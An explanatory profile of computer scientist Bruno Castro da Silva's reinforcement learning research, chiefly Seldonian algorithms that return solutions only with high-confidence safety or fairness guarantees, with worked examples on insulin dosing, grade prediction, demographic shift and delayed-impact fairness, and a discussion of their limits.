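# Bruno Castro da Silva on Seldonian algorithms and safe reinforcement learning

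## From traffic control in Brazil to reusable robot skills, 2004 to 2015

Bruno Castro da Silva is a computer scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst (UMass) who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. He and Philip Thomas direct the university's Autonomous Learning Laboratory, which focuses on AI safety, reinforcement learning and their overlap. His main contribution to AI safety is a 2019 *Science* paper he co-authored, which introduced Seldonian algorithms. These algorithms return a solution only when the data show with high confidence that it meets limits the user has set. For most of the fifteen years before that paper, he studied how a machine can reuse what it has learned when its task or surroundings change.

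Da Silva earned his bachelor's degree (2004) and master's (2007) at the Federal University of Rio Grande do Sul (UFRGS) in Porto Alegre. Ana Bazzan supervised his master's and wrote a series of papers on traffic control with him. He then moved to UMass Amherst, where he finished a doctorate in 2014 under Andrew Barto, who founded the Autonomous Learning Laboratory and wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Richard Sutton. He then spent a summer at Adobe Research and took a postdoctoral post at MIT's Aerospace Controls Laboratory in 2015. Between 2011 and 2018 he also made several research visits to a neuroscience laboratory in Rome, where he developed control algorithms for a humanoid robot. He returned to UFRGS and became an associate professor there. According to UMass Amherst, he joined its faculty as an assistant professor in 2021. His homepage also lists him as an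 assistant professor, though its publication list stops at 2023.

### Learning by trial and error in a changing world

Controlling the traffic lights at a single crossing is a simple example of reinforcement learning. The *state* is what the controller can observe, here six cars waiting on the north–south road, two on the east–west road, and a green light for east–west. The *actions* are to keep the light or change it. After each step the controller receives a *reward*, here minus the number of cars still waiting. In this example, no new cars arrive, and changing the light takes one step in which nobody moves. Keeping the light clears the two east–west cars and leaves six waiting, so the rewards over three steps are −6, −6 and −6. Changing it gives −8, then −4 and −2 as the longer queue drains. Keeping the light gives a better reward on the first step, but its total after three steps is worse,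 at −18 compared with −14.

Reinforcement learning therefore aims to maximize the *return*, the sum of rewards over time, G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. The discount factor γ, which is below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the return is about −13.2 for changing the light and about −16.3 for keeping it. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. The controller starts without these figures and improves its policy by trying actions and keeping estimates of the returns that follow.

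Those estimates help only while traffic at the crossing behaves as it did when the controller gathered them. Real traffic flows into a city in the morning and out of it in the evening. A controller with a single set of estimates overwrites in the afternoon what it learned in the morning, and has to relearn it the next day. In *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection* (2006), da Silva, Basso and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning with context detection, or RL-CD. The agent (the program that acts and learns) keeps several partial models of its surroundings, each with its own policy. Each model predicts which state and reward will follow an action. At every step the agent compares what happened with each model's prediction and updates a running score of that model's accuracy. It follows the policy of the model with the best score and updates only that model with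 the new observation, so evening traffic leaves the morning model unchanged. If even the best score falls below a threshold, the agent starts a blank model. Nobody has to specify how many traffic patterns exist or when they change.

In the same year, da Silva, Bazzan and others applied reinforcement learning to changing traffic at simulated junctions. RL-CD can react only once its predictions have begun to fail, so the lights follow the wrong plan for a while. Choosing the threshold also takes judgement, because a strict one makes RL-CD treat random fluctuations as new contexts. Da Silva returned to the delay in a 2021 paper with Bazzan and Lucas Alegre on detecting context changes quickly and with high statistical confidence.

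### Learning parameterized skills

An agent running RL-CD chooses among policies it already has, and it may have none that suits a case between two familiar ones. In his doctoral work, da Silva replaced the collection of policies with a function that produces a new policy on demand. *Learning Parameterized Skills* (da Silva, Konidaris and Barto, 2012) starts with the example of a football-playing robot that must be able to kick a ball to any spot with any force. The robot could never finish learning every kick separately, so it should learn a few and work out the rest from those.

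A policy in this work is a list of N numbers, θ, that fixes how the robot moves. A task is a shorter list of numbers, τ, such as the coordinates of a target. A parameterized skill is a function Θ that takes τ and returns θ, and the best such function maximises

∫ P(τ) J(π_Θ(τ), τ) dτ,

where P(τ) is the probability density of task τ and J is the expected return of the chosen policy on that task. In words, the skill should do well on average over the tasks the robot will meet. The method has four steps:

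1. Draw sample tasks from P and learn a good policy for each one in the ordinary way.
2. Treat each learned policy as a point in N-dimensional space, and estimate how many separate surfaces the points lie on.
3. Train a classifier that assigns any task to one of those surfaces.
4. For each surface, fit N regression models, one per policy parameter, that predict the parameter's value from τ.

Given a new task, the classifier picks the surface and the regressions compute the policy, with no further practice. The method assumes, in step 2, that related tasks have related solutions. If moving the target slightly requires only a slight change in θ, the good policies form a thin, smooth surface inside a much larger space, and a few samples are enough to trace it. If good policies were scattered at random, the regressions could not predict them from the task. Da Silva and his co-authors allow for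 cases where a small change of target requires a quite different movement, so the method looks for several surfaces.

The three researchers tested the method on a simulated arm that throws darts. The arm had three links and a motor on only one joint. It stood in a room 3 metres high and 4 metres wide, with targets anywhere on the walls or ceiling. Thirty-seven numbers defined a throw, one for the moment of release and 36 for the movement. The researchers drew 60 targets at random and, for each, ran a search that adjusted the policy after every 20 throws until a dart landed within 5 centimetres. The resulting policies fell on two separate surfaces, with the break at targets straight above the arm. Throwing left and throwing right were different skills, and the analysis separated them without labels. Each surface had two dimensions, as one would expect when two coordinates describe the target.

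With 6 training examples, the predicted parameters for unfamiliar targets came within 6 per cent of a known good solution, and with about 15 examples they came within 3 per cent. Small parameter errors still caused sizeable misses. On a target surface 10 metres long, the first throw at a new target landed on average 70 centimetres away after 10 examples and 30 centimetres away after 24. The predictions were more useful as a starting point for practice. Learning a throw from scratch took 22 policy updates on average, compared with 4 when starting from a skill trained on 9 examples and 2 when starting from one trained on 20 or more.

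These savings don't count the updates needed to learn the examples. If each example takes the full 22 updates, 9 of them take 198. Each later target then saves 18, so the skill breaks even after 11 new targets. With 20 examples, it breaks even after 22. The examples probably took fewer updates than this, because the researchers started each search from a policy they had already found for an earlier target. Still, a robot with two or three fixed jobs would gain nothing from the method.

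*Reinforcement Learning with Parameterized Actions* (2015), by Konidaris and his co-authors, credits the 2012 paper with introducing the idea of a parameterized skill. Jens Kober and colleagues also published a closely related method in 2012, which adjusts a robot's movements to new targets. Their method assumes that one basic type of movement will serve for every task, so it cannot represent the break between left and right throws.

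### What to practise, and a test on a real robot

Drawing practice targets at random wastes effort on easy ones. Da Silva, Konidaris and Barto (2014), in *Active Learning of Parameterized Skills*, worked out a rule for choosing the next task to practise. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives, for every task, a predicted performance μ(τ) and a standard deviation σ(τ) expressing how uncertain the prediction is. For each candidate task the program supposes that practice goes well and that performance there reaches the top of a 95 per cent confidence interval, μ(τ) + 1.96σ(τ). It then recomputes the predictions for all other tasks and adds up the gains, weighted by how often each task will occur:

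EISP(τ) = ∫ P(τ′) (μ̂(τ′) − μ(τ′)) dτ′,

where μ̂ is the prediction after the imagined practice and EISP stands for expected improvement in skill performance. The agent practises the task with the highest value, updates the skill, measures the result and repeats. Because a skill improves with practice, old measurements go stale, and the researchers built the model so that measurements close together in time count as more strongly related.

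They tested the rule on a simulated catapult on mountainous ground. The skill was given only the horizontal distance to the target and had to supply a launch angle and speed, with no information about the height of the terrain. Across 50 randomly generated terrains, the new rule did better than random choice and two standard criteria from Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for finding the maximum of a function that takes a lot of time or resources to measure. One of these, "expected improvement", did worst of all because it led the agent to keep practising shots it could already make. The other, "lower confidence bound", led it to keep practising shots that were too hard to improve. The EISP rule looks only one step ahead, which da Silva and his co-authors note may be too short-sighted for some problems.

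The dart arm and the catapult were simulated. In *Learning Parameterized Motor Skills on a Humanoid Robot*, da Silva, Baldassarre and colleagues (2014) applied the method to an iCub, a humanoid robot about the size of a three-and-a-half-year-old child. The robot had to throw plastic balls at bottles on a board 90 centimetres square. The researchers first recorded an overhand throw by guiding the robot's body through it, then varied the throw using seven parameters, including the torso angles, the speed of rotation and the extension of the elbow. For each training target, they ran the search until the robot could hit it four times out of five.

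A physical robot can make only a limited number of throws, so the team also trained on the misses. A throw that misses its target is still a correct solution for the spot where the ball landed. The researchers added such throws to the training set if their parameters lay close to a surface the method had already found. This is easy with throwing because it is obvious which task a failed attempt would have solved. In many other kinds of work, the robot would first have to learn this.

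Again the policies fell on two surfaces, one for targets on the left and one for targets on the right. After about 8 training examples, the robot missed new targets by an average of 6 centimetres, which was the diameter of a bottle and usually close enough to knock it over. Reusing the throw for the nearest known target gave consistently larger misses. The iCub had an easier problem than the simulated dart arm because it started from a human demonstration and had 7 parameters to set instead of 37. Even so, the experiment showed that the method could work with the few examples that are practical to collect on a real robot.

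### Transfer since 2022, and two research aims

Da Silva's later work on transfer, much of it with Alegre and Bazzan, turned from parameterized skills, which adapt to new targets, to agents that adapt to changes in what the user wants. The reward is written as a weighted sum, r = φ·w, where φ lists features of what happened (say, speed and fuel burnt) and w gives the importance of each. A policy's *successor features*, ψ, are the discounted totals of those features that it is expected to collect, so ψ·w gives its value under any weights without new learning. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Barreto and colleagues, proved the generalized policy improvement theorem. It shows that an agent that takes, in each state, the action with the highest value under any of its stored policies does at least as well as every one of them if the value estimates are exact,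 though it may still fall short of the best possible policy. At ICML in 2022, Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva presented a way to build a set containing an optimal policy for every choice of weights, but such sets often grow exponentially with the number of features. At NeurIPS in 2023, with Ann Nowé, they extended policy improvement to planning with approximate models. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025), by Alegre, Barreto, da Silva and colleagues, reduces the number of stored policies by training a further policy that blends them by changing the weights from state to state. The paper proves that this gives optimal behaviour for every weighting with no more stored policies than the complete set needs. In Minecart, a standard test problem, two or three stored policies were enough for close to optimal performance, and on a simulated robot arm the method's advantage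 over the 2022 method grew as the number of features rose from two to eight. The proof assumes that training has fully converged, but the experiments used neural networks that only approximate the solution.

On his homepage, da Silva describes his ultimate goal as reinforcement learning that people can use widely and safely in homes and workplaces, with little human intervention. He names two problems. The first is how to design general-purpose algorithms that break complex tasks into simpler ones and learn reusable skills for them. The second is how to ensure that the learning of those skills "meets user-specified safety requirements with high probability". The dart, catapult and iCub studies address the first problem. They maximise average performance over tasks, so a skill that does very well on average can still, for a particular target, produce a movement that its user would never have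 allowed. The method also had no check that could stop a predicted policy before the robot carried it out.

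## The 2019 Science paper and how a Seldonian algorithm works

*Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, by Thomas, Castro da Silva and four colleagues, appeared in *Science* on 22 November 2019. Its framework is built around the kind of check that Castro da Silva's robot skills lacked. They submitted the paper in November 2016 and again in August 2017. That month, Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) also released a preprint, *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*.

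According to the *Science* paper's statement of contributions, Philip Thomas conceived the idea, with early guidance from Andrew Barto, and developed the formal framework with Emma Brunskill of Stanford. Da Silva, whose own field is reinforcement learning, was then at UFRGS in Brazil and worked mainly with Thomas on the regression experiments, in which a program learns to predict a number. Stephen Giguere and Yuriy Brun of UMass, who did not coauthor the preprint, concentrated on classification. Thomas and Brunskill concentrated on reinforcement learning.

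### Constraining the algorithm instead of the solution

The designer of a machine learning algorithm normally starts by defining an objective f, such as the accuracy of predictions or the expected return of a policy. The algorithm then searches a set Θ for the solution θ that maximises f(θ). A user who wants to rule out a harm can either add a penalty for it to f or remove the harmful solutions from Θ, but both require knowledge that the user seldom has.

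Thomas and colleagues show this with an invented company that predicts job applicants' aptitude from a score for their CVs. Applicants come in equal numbers from two groups. Aptitude averages 1 in group A and −1 in group B, and the CV score is aptitude plus random noise. The most accurate straight-line prediction is two thirds of the CV score, because an extreme score is probably extreme partly by chance. The predictions average 0.67 for group A and −0.67 for group B, so they underrate A by an average of a third of a point and overrate B by the same amount. More data would not close this 0.67 gap between the groups' average errors. The gap arises even though the program never sees an applicant's group and the records contain no bias.

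The company could subtract a penalty from f equal to the gap multiplied by a weight λ. The researchers found that a λ of about 4.9 brings the average gap down to 0.1, but they had to simulate the problem many times to find it, which a company with one set of records can't do. Even with the right λ, a small and unrepresentative sample can produce a rule with a large gap.

The Seldonian approach changes what the designer has to solve. The search is now over algorithms a, where a(D) is the solution that algorithm a returns when given data D:

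maximise f(a) over all a in A, subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i.

Each gᵢ measures undesirable behaviour and is above zero when a solution breaks the user's limit, and δᵢ is the largest acceptable probability of returning such a solution. For the job applicants, g(θ) could be the size of the gap minus 0.1. The probability comes from chance in which data are collected, since any particular solution either breaks the limit or doesn't. With δ = 0.05, if the company gathered many fresh sets of records and ran the algorithm on each, at most about 5 per cent of the runs would return a rule that broke the limit.

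Finding the best algorithm of this kind is usually intractable, so a Seldonian algorithm must satisfy the constraints but only has to try to do well on f.

Because the constraint applies to the algorithm, the designer has to satisfy it in advance for whatever limits users later choose. The user supplies only g and δ. Nobody can tell which connections in a neural network would make a robot injure someone, but most people can recognise an injury in a log of what the robot did. On UMass Amherst's *AI Safety* page, the researchers argue that when a system misbehaves, people should ask how its designers could have let the user prevent it, rather than what the user did wrong.

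Seldonian algorithms are named after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. In the 2019 UMass Amherst press release *New Machine Learning Algorithms Offer Safety and Fairness Guarantees*, Thomas explains that Asimov's robots are unable to act because they must be certain of harming nobody. Seldon solved this by reasoning about safety in terms of probability.

### Candidate selection and the safety test

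The paper's regression algorithm first splits the data into parts of 20 and 80 per cent. Candidate selection uses only the smaller part to search for the most accurate solution among those it predicts will pass the later test. The prediction is pessimistic because otherwise the search would often choose a solution that barely passes on the smaller part and fails on the larger one.

The safety test then uses the larger part to compute an upper confidence bound on g for the candidate. If the bound is zero or less, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns No Solution Found (NSF). The algorithm splits the data because a bad candidate can pass by luck. If the algorithm tried 100 bad candidates on the same data, each with a 5 per cent chance of passing, five would pass on average. With a single candidate and fresh data, the chance stays at 5 per cent however poor the candidate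 is.

Suppose a clinic wants a program that reads photographs of skin, and counts each wrong reading as a harm. It will accept harm in at most 10 per cent of cases, so g(θ) is the true harm rate minus 0.10, and it sets δ at 0.05. On the held-out photographs, the candidate is wrong 6 per cent of the time. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent measurements is likely to stray from the true average. It works for any distribution as long as the measurements lie in a known range, here 0 for a correct reading and 1 for a wrong one. With m held-out cases, the upper bound is

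0.06 + √(ln(1/δ) / 2m).

With 1,000 cases, the second term is 0.039 and the bound is about 9.9 per cent, so the candidate passes. With 500 cases, the second term is 0.055 and the bound is about 11.5 per cent, so the clinic gets NSF. The program and its observed harm rate are the same, but there is too little evidence for it to pass. A stricter δ also raises the bound. At δ = 0.01, the bound is 10.8 per cent even with 1,000 cases, and the candidate fails. Candidates closer to the limit need more held-out cases to pass, and one that was wrong 9 per cent of the time would need about 15,000.

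Hoeffding's inequality needs so much data because it holds for every possible distribution. Student's t-test assumes that the average follows a normal distribution, which is roughly true for large samples. With 500 photographs it gives a bound of about 7.8 per cent, and the candidate passes. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on a reasonable but false assumption of this kind. In their job-applicant problem, the Hoeffding version needed about 300,000 applicants before it returned a solution more often than not, and the t-test version needed about 10,000. Over 200 trials, the Hoeffding version never returned a rule that broke the limit, while the t-test version did so in fewer than 5 per cent of trials.

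A user could easily misread δ, which limits the share of all runs that return a bad solution, with runs that end in NSF counted as successes. If every candidate broke the limit, the safety test would still pass up to 5 per cent of them, and every solution the user received would be bad. A low δ is therefore most reassuring when the algorithm returns solutions often.

### Predicting the grades of Brazilian students

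The experiment that da Silva and Thomas concentrated on used the records of 43,303 students in Brazil. The task was to use nine entrance exam scores to predict each student's average grade over the first three semesters of university, on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers defined unfairness as a difference between the sexes in average prediction error and set the limit at 0.05 grade points, with δ = 0.05.

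Three standard methods (linear regression, a neural network and a random forest) overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's, with a gap of 0.27 or 0.28 points. Two versions of the quasi-Seldonian algorithm reduced the gap to 0.03 and a third reduced it to 0.01, though their predictions were slightly less accurate overall. A penalty with λ = 0.1 only reduced the gap to 0.26. With λ = 1 the gap fell to 0.04, so a penalty could have worked here if the user happened to choose the right weight.

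The quasi-Seldonian algorithms never returned NSF, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because any two training sets were almost identical. The researchers trained each algorithm 43,303 times, leaving out a different student each time. The experiment shows that the method can remove a real bias with a modest loss of accuracy, but it provides little evidence about whether the failure rate would stay below 5 per cent on fresh data.

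The classification experiments tested that directly. The task was to predict whether a student's grade point average would reach 3.0. The researchers drew 250 random training sets of each size. Users could enter a definition of unfairness as a formula, and the researchers tested five definitions already common in the field.

| Definition | What must be similar for men and women | Limit |
|---|---|---|
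| Disparate impact | Share predicted to reach 3.0, compared as a ratio | At least 0.8 |
| Demographic parity | Share predicted to reach 3.0, compared as a difference | 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | Share of stronger students wrongly predicted to fall short | 0.2 |
| Predictive equality | Share of weaker students wrongly predicted to reach 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | Both kinds of error | 0.35 |

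The Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian classifiers broke the limit in fewer than 5 per cent of trials for every definition and every amount of data. Two leading fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each broke it far more often under at least one definition. That comparison is partly unfair, because Fairness Constraints was designed only for disparate impact and Fairlearn did not cover disparate impact at all. The results on small data sets are more informative, because both methods often returned unfair classifiers there even under definitions they were designed for. With little data, the Seldonian algorithms often returned NSF, and some of the classifiers they did return were less accurate.

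### Insulin dosing and safe policy improvement

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, which does damage over the years, and too much can push it low enough to cause confusion, coma or death. A dose calculator works out the injection as

(blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrate in the meal / CR,

where CF and CR are two numbers that a doctor has to tune for each patient. Thomas and Brunskill used a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. The starting policy drew CR and CF at random each day from ranges that a doctor might propose. The algorithm could replace it with any of 27 narrower ranges.

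This is a case of safe policy improvement, which means replacing a policy in use only when there is high confidence that the new one is no worse by a chosen measure. The constraint was

g(θ) = E[r′ | old policy] − E[r′ | θ],

where r′ is a score for one day that becomes more negative as blood sugar falls further below target. If the old policy averages −0.05 and the new one −0.03, g is −0.02 and the change is allowed. If the new one averages −0.08, g is +0.03 and the change breaks the constraint. The algorithm estimated each new policy's score from days spent under the old one, by importance sampling. With only 27 candidates, it could test them all on the same data without a split. To keep the total risk at 5 per cent, it divided δ by 28, for the 27 candidates and the old policy.

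In 200 trials, the quasi-Seldonian algorithm began to change the policy after about one month of simulated data, and after five months it always did. The 2017 preprint had put this at three to six months. None of the new policies made low blood sugar more common. A standard algorithm without the constraint always changed the policy, and with little data it often made low blood sugar more common, even though its objective penalised this. The standard algorithm became reliable after about 75 days, roughly when the quasi-Seldonian algorithm began returning solutions frequently, so the guarantee added little delay. Repeating the test on ten simulated adults gave failure rates well below 5 per cent. Stanford News reported in November 2019 that the group was not ready to test the algorithm on real people.

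Thomas had already published two forerunners of this method with Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh of Adobe Research. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015) gave a way to compute a lower confidence bound on a new policy's return from old data. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015) added the data split, the single candidate, the safety test and the NSF answer. The user chose a minimum acceptable return, and the probability that the algorithm would output a policy with a lower return was at most δ.

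The 2015 method protected only against a decline in the main objective. That was enough for choosing online advertisements, one of its test cases, where the harm to avoid was a loss of clicks. In the insulin problem, the main objective penalises both high and low blood sugar, so a policy can improve on it by reducing high blood sugar while increasing low blood sugar. The 2015 method could accept that policy. The 2019 framework lets the doctor rule it out by defining r′ separately from the objective. Both versions compare the new policy with a baseline, so if the doctor's original policy was dangerous, a new policy that is no worse may be dangerous too.

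### Limits of the guarantee

Thomas and colleagues state that their framework does not give machines human values or prevent harms that the user never considered. In their insulin experiment, for example, the new policies often increased the time that the patient spent with high blood sugar, because the constraint covered only low blood sugar. They ran the experiment again with a limit on high blood sugar, and the algorithm correctly returned NSF in all 32 trials, since each of the 27 candidates either broke that limit or did worse on the main objective. Adding a limit is a good solution, but only once somebody has noticed the harm.

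The authors defend quasi-Seldonian algorithms by pointing out that medical researchers routinely rely on the same approximate tests. They also ask designers to state their assumptions openly. This defence is weakest for rare harms. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent, the true harm rate is 2 per cent, and the safety test has 100 cases. The chance that none of the 100 shows harm is 13 per cent. The t-test would then find no variation in the data, put the upper bound at zero and pass the candidate, so the real failure rate would be 13 per cent instead of the intended 5. With Hoeffding's inequality, the bound would be about 12 per cent and the algorithm would return NSF. That version needs more data, but it is more trustworthy for rare and serious harms.

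Because of that caution, Seldonian algorithms often return NSF. An algorithm that always returned NSF would satisfy the definition but be useless. The *Science* paper argues that a shortage of data does not justify using methods without guarantees, and that better algorithms will need less data. Thomas said in the 2019 press release that there was "massive room for improvement". *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) later added a second requirement, that the probability of finding an acceptable solution, if one exists, should approach 1 as data accumulate. Returning NSF is harmless only where people can carry on as before, and the *Science* paper accepts that the framework may not suit problems in which somebody has to make a new decision.

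The value of δ limits the chance of violating one constraint in one run. With two constraints at 5 per cent each, the chance of violating at least one can reach 10 per cent, unless the user combines them into one. A hospital that reran the algorithm every month for a year with one constraint at 5 per cent could face up to a 60 per cent chance of receiving at least one solution that violates it. The authors left a version for repeated use to future work.

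*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) raises a different objection, that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the solution it returns but can't regulate a model that someone else trained. The safety test works for any candidate, so it could still accept or reject such a model, but it can't adjust one that fails. This limitation matters more now that many organisations buy their models instead of training them.

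The guarantee also depends on correct proofs and on data that nobody has tampered with. UMass Amherst's *AI Safety Research* page lists a 2022 paper with a machine-checked proof of some of the safety components used in reinforcement learning. The held-out data must also resemble the cases the solution will be used on. If the mix of students changes, a grade predictor that passed its test on one generation of applicants has no guarantee for the next.

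## Fairness guarantees when populations shift or effects are delayed, 2020 to 2022

A Seldonian guarantee may not hold if the population changes. It also covers only recorded outcomes, and loan records do not usually show how applicants were doing two years later. In 2022, da Silva and his colleagues at UMass published an algorithm for each problem.

### When the mix of people changes

Suppose a university uses a classifier to predict which applicants will do well, and wants it to underrate no more than 20 per cent of strong female applicants. The classifier underrates 30 per cent of those from state schools and 10 per cent of those from private schools. If a quarter of the strong female applicants in the records went to state schools, the overall rate is 15 per cent, and with enough data the classifier passes the fairness test. If the university then widens its recruitment and three quarters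 come from state schools, the rate rises to 25 per cent, which breaks the limit even though the classifier treats each kind of applicant as before.

Such a change is called a demographic shift. *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (2022), by Stephen Giguere, Blossom Metevier, da Silva and three others, introduced Shifty, a family of algorithms that keep the guarantee after the shift without any data from the new population. The user names the attribute whose proportions may change, such as race or sex. The guarantee depends on the assumption that everything else stays the same within each group, so in the example, new state-school applicants must resemble earlier ones.

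If the user knows the new proportions, Shifty can correct for them in the safety test by giving each held-out record a weight, equal to its group's new share divided by its old share. Here a state-school record gets 0.75/0.25 = 3 and a private-school record gets 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. The weighted rate is

0.25 × 0.30 × 3 + 0.75 × 0.10 × 1/3 = 0.25,

which is the rate the university would see after the shift. The algorithm then puts a confidence bound on the weighted values in the usual way. The correction has a price, because each value can now be as high as 3 instead of 1. With Hoeffding's inequality, the test needs nine times as many records to reach the same margin of error.

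Often the user knows only a range for each proportion, so the candidate has to pass under the least favourable mix the ranges allow. If the state-school share could be anywhere from 25 to 40 per cent, the worst case is 18 per cent underrated, and the classifier can pass with enough data. If the share could be anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent, the worst case is 22 per cent, and the algorithm should return NSF however much data the university has. With two groups and a simple rate, the worst mix is at one end of the range, but with more groups the algorithm has to search for it. Wide ranges make NSF more likely, but if the ranges are narrow and the real population falls outside them, the guarantee no longer applies.

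Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the UCI Adult data set, a standard collection of US census records, and on Brazilian students' entrance exams and later results. Under demographic shift, Shifty's models stayed within the fairness limits, while models from existing methods did not. The researchers published these results as graphs, without exact failure rates.

Buchner, Schutte and colleagues (2023), in *[RE] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, later reran the experiments independently with the original code and released the raw numbers. They confirmed that Shifty reliably kept its fairness guarantee, but could not confirm the other main claim, that with enough data it loses no accuracy. Shifty and the rival methods used different kinds of classifier and different search procedures, so it is hard to tell how much of any difference in accuracy comes from the guarantee. In principle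 Shifty works with any type of model, but the published code used a single search method that needs more computing time and larger data sets than the usual methods. Buchner and colleagues also found that some settings in the code differed from those in the original paper.

### How a fair loan rule can do harm later

Shifty still evaluates a decision's fairness using what is known when the decision is made. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), by Liu and colleagues, showed that decisions that look fair by that standard can leave a disadvantaged group worse off.

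In a hypothetical example, repaying a bank loan raises the borrower's credit score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100, so a loan raises the score on average only if the chance of repayment is above two thirds. The bank approves 60 per cent of applicants from group A and 20 per cent from group B. The approved B applicants each have an 80 per cent chance of repaying, so they gain 20 points on average. To help group B, the bank equalises the approval rates, which satisfies demographic parity exactly, by lending to a further 40 of every 100 B applicants. These borrowers each have a 50 per cent chance of repaying and lose 25 points on average. As a result, the average change across all group B applicants goes from a gain of 4 points to a loss of 6.

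This calculation depends on how a loan changes a credit score. Liu and colleagues assumed this relationship was known, as did most later work on the problem. A bank would struggle to write such a formula for savings or debt two years after a decision, because so many other things affect both.

### Importance sampling and the ELF algorithm

*Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, by Aline Weber, Metevier, Yuriy Brun, Thomas and da Silva, uses records instead of the formula. Its algorithm, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), needs a record of what the old classifier predicted for each person and a later measurement of how that person fared. These measurements reflect the old classifier's decisions, so running a new classifier on the same records shows what it would decide, but not what would have happened to the people it treats differently.

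Reinforcement learning researchers call this problem off-policy evaluation. ELF treats the person's details as the state, the prediction as the action and the delayed impact as the reward. It then uses importance sampling, which multiplies each recorded impact by

probability of that decision under the new rule / probability of that decision under the old rule.

Say the old rule approved half of all applicants at random and the new one would approve 80 per cent. Approved applicants get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and refused applicants get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the later impact is 10 for an approved applicant and 5 for a refused one, the estimate for the new rule is

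0.5 × 1.6 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 5 = 9.

The direct calculation, 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5, also gives 9, and the bank learned this without applying the new rule to anyone. In practice, the probabilities depend on each applicant's details, so each record has its own weight.

The constraint is g(θ) = τ − E[I | group], where I is the delayed impact under the new rule and τ is the lowest acceptable average for the group. If the bank sets τ at 7.5, the average under the old rule, the estimate of g is −1.5. ELF then runs the usual safety test on g. The weighted impacts in this example are either 16 or 2, so passing the test using Hoeffding's inequality with δ = 0.1 would require just over 100 held-out applicants from the group. Users can add constraints for other groups, for accuracy or for static fairness. If τ comes from past records, the guarantee is only that the new rule beats the recorded average,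 which in a small sample may be lower than the old rule's true average.

Importance sampling fails if the old rule never produced a decision that the new one might, because no weight can make up for missing records. Weber and colleagues point out that many classifiers give every label some probability, but this helps only if the old decisions were drawn at random from those probabilities. A bank that approves everybody above a fixed score has no records of similar people whom it refused. Deliberately randomizing decisions can be hard to defend, and Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, give the example of deciding bail by coin flip.

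Decisions that the old rule rarely made also increase the amount of data needed. If the new rule would approve an applicant with probability 0.9 and the old rule did so with probability 0.01, the weight is 90. With impacts between 0 and 10, the weighted values could reach 900 instead of 16, and Hoeffding's inequality would require about 3,000 times as many records for the same margin.

Lending, the paper's running example, is one of the harder settings for collecting the data ELF needs. ELF uses repayment outcomes to measure accuracy, but a bank never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. ELF also uses applicants' savings two years later to test for fairness, and the bank may have no way to look these up for people it refused.

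### The foster-care experiment

The researchers tested ELF on US records of young people leaving foster care. The classifier used five facts about each person's education and employment to predict whether they would have a full-time job. Such a prediction could affect a young person's later life if, for example, an agency used it to decide who received extra financial aid. There was one constraint for White people and one for Black people, each with δ = 0.1, requiring that the group's average delayed impact be no worse than under the old classifier.

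Much of this data was artificial. The researchers resampled the job labels so that they depended on race as well as on the five facts, and they generated the delayed impact from a formula:

I = αŶ + (1 − α) × noise,

where Ŷ is 1 if the classifier predicts a job and 0 if it doesn't. The noise averaged 2 for White people and 1 for Black people. The number α sets how much the prediction matters, and the main results used α = 0.9.

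In 500 trials at each amount of data, ELF never returned a model that broke either constraint. It was compared with ordinary logistic regression and three methods that enforce static fairness, including the 2019 quasi-Seldonian algorithm. Their models always broke the constraint for Black people, and often or always broke the one for White people. With 1,000 records, ELF was 83 per cent accurate and the others were above 90 per cent, though the gap narrowed with more data. ELF returned no solution with fewer than 1,000 records, but with 4,096 it returned one 91 per cent of the time.

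The comparison favors ELF. In the formula, predicting a job adds the same amount to anyone's impact, so a classifier meets the constraint if it predicts jobs for each race at least as often as the old one did. A user could have given the 2019 algorithm that requirement directly, without any data about later life. The rival algorithms failed because they were run without it. The experiment is a better test of the importance sampling, which had to recover the effect of the predictions from noisy impacts. When the researchers reduced α, making the effect harder to separate from the noise, ELF returned NSF more often and lost some accuracy but still returned no unfair models. Real impacts would vary from person to person, since the same financial aid might help some young people far more than others.

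Weber and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only if the world does not change between when the data are collected and when the classifier is used. This assumption is common in machine learning, but it is harder to defend here because the effects take so long to measure. If the impact is savings after two years, even the newest complete records describe decisions made two years ago. The bank must then wait another two years to find out what the new rule did. They leave guarantees for a changing world to future work.

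ELF also assumes that a decision affects a person in the same way whichever classifier made it. That is reasonable for one loan, but less so for a whole lending policy. If a large bank goes from approving half of its applicants to approving 80 per cent, more borrowers will compete for the same houses, and each loan may benefit its recipient less than the old records suggest.

### What an average can hide

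Even when conditions do not change, a group's average can rise while more of its members are harmed. Suppose that, in the earlier example, one approved applicant in five defaults and ends up at −10, while the other four end up at 15. The average for approved applicants is still 10, so the estimate still rises from 7.5 under the old rule to 9 under the new one. But the share of all applicants who end up at −10 rises from 10 to 16 per cent.

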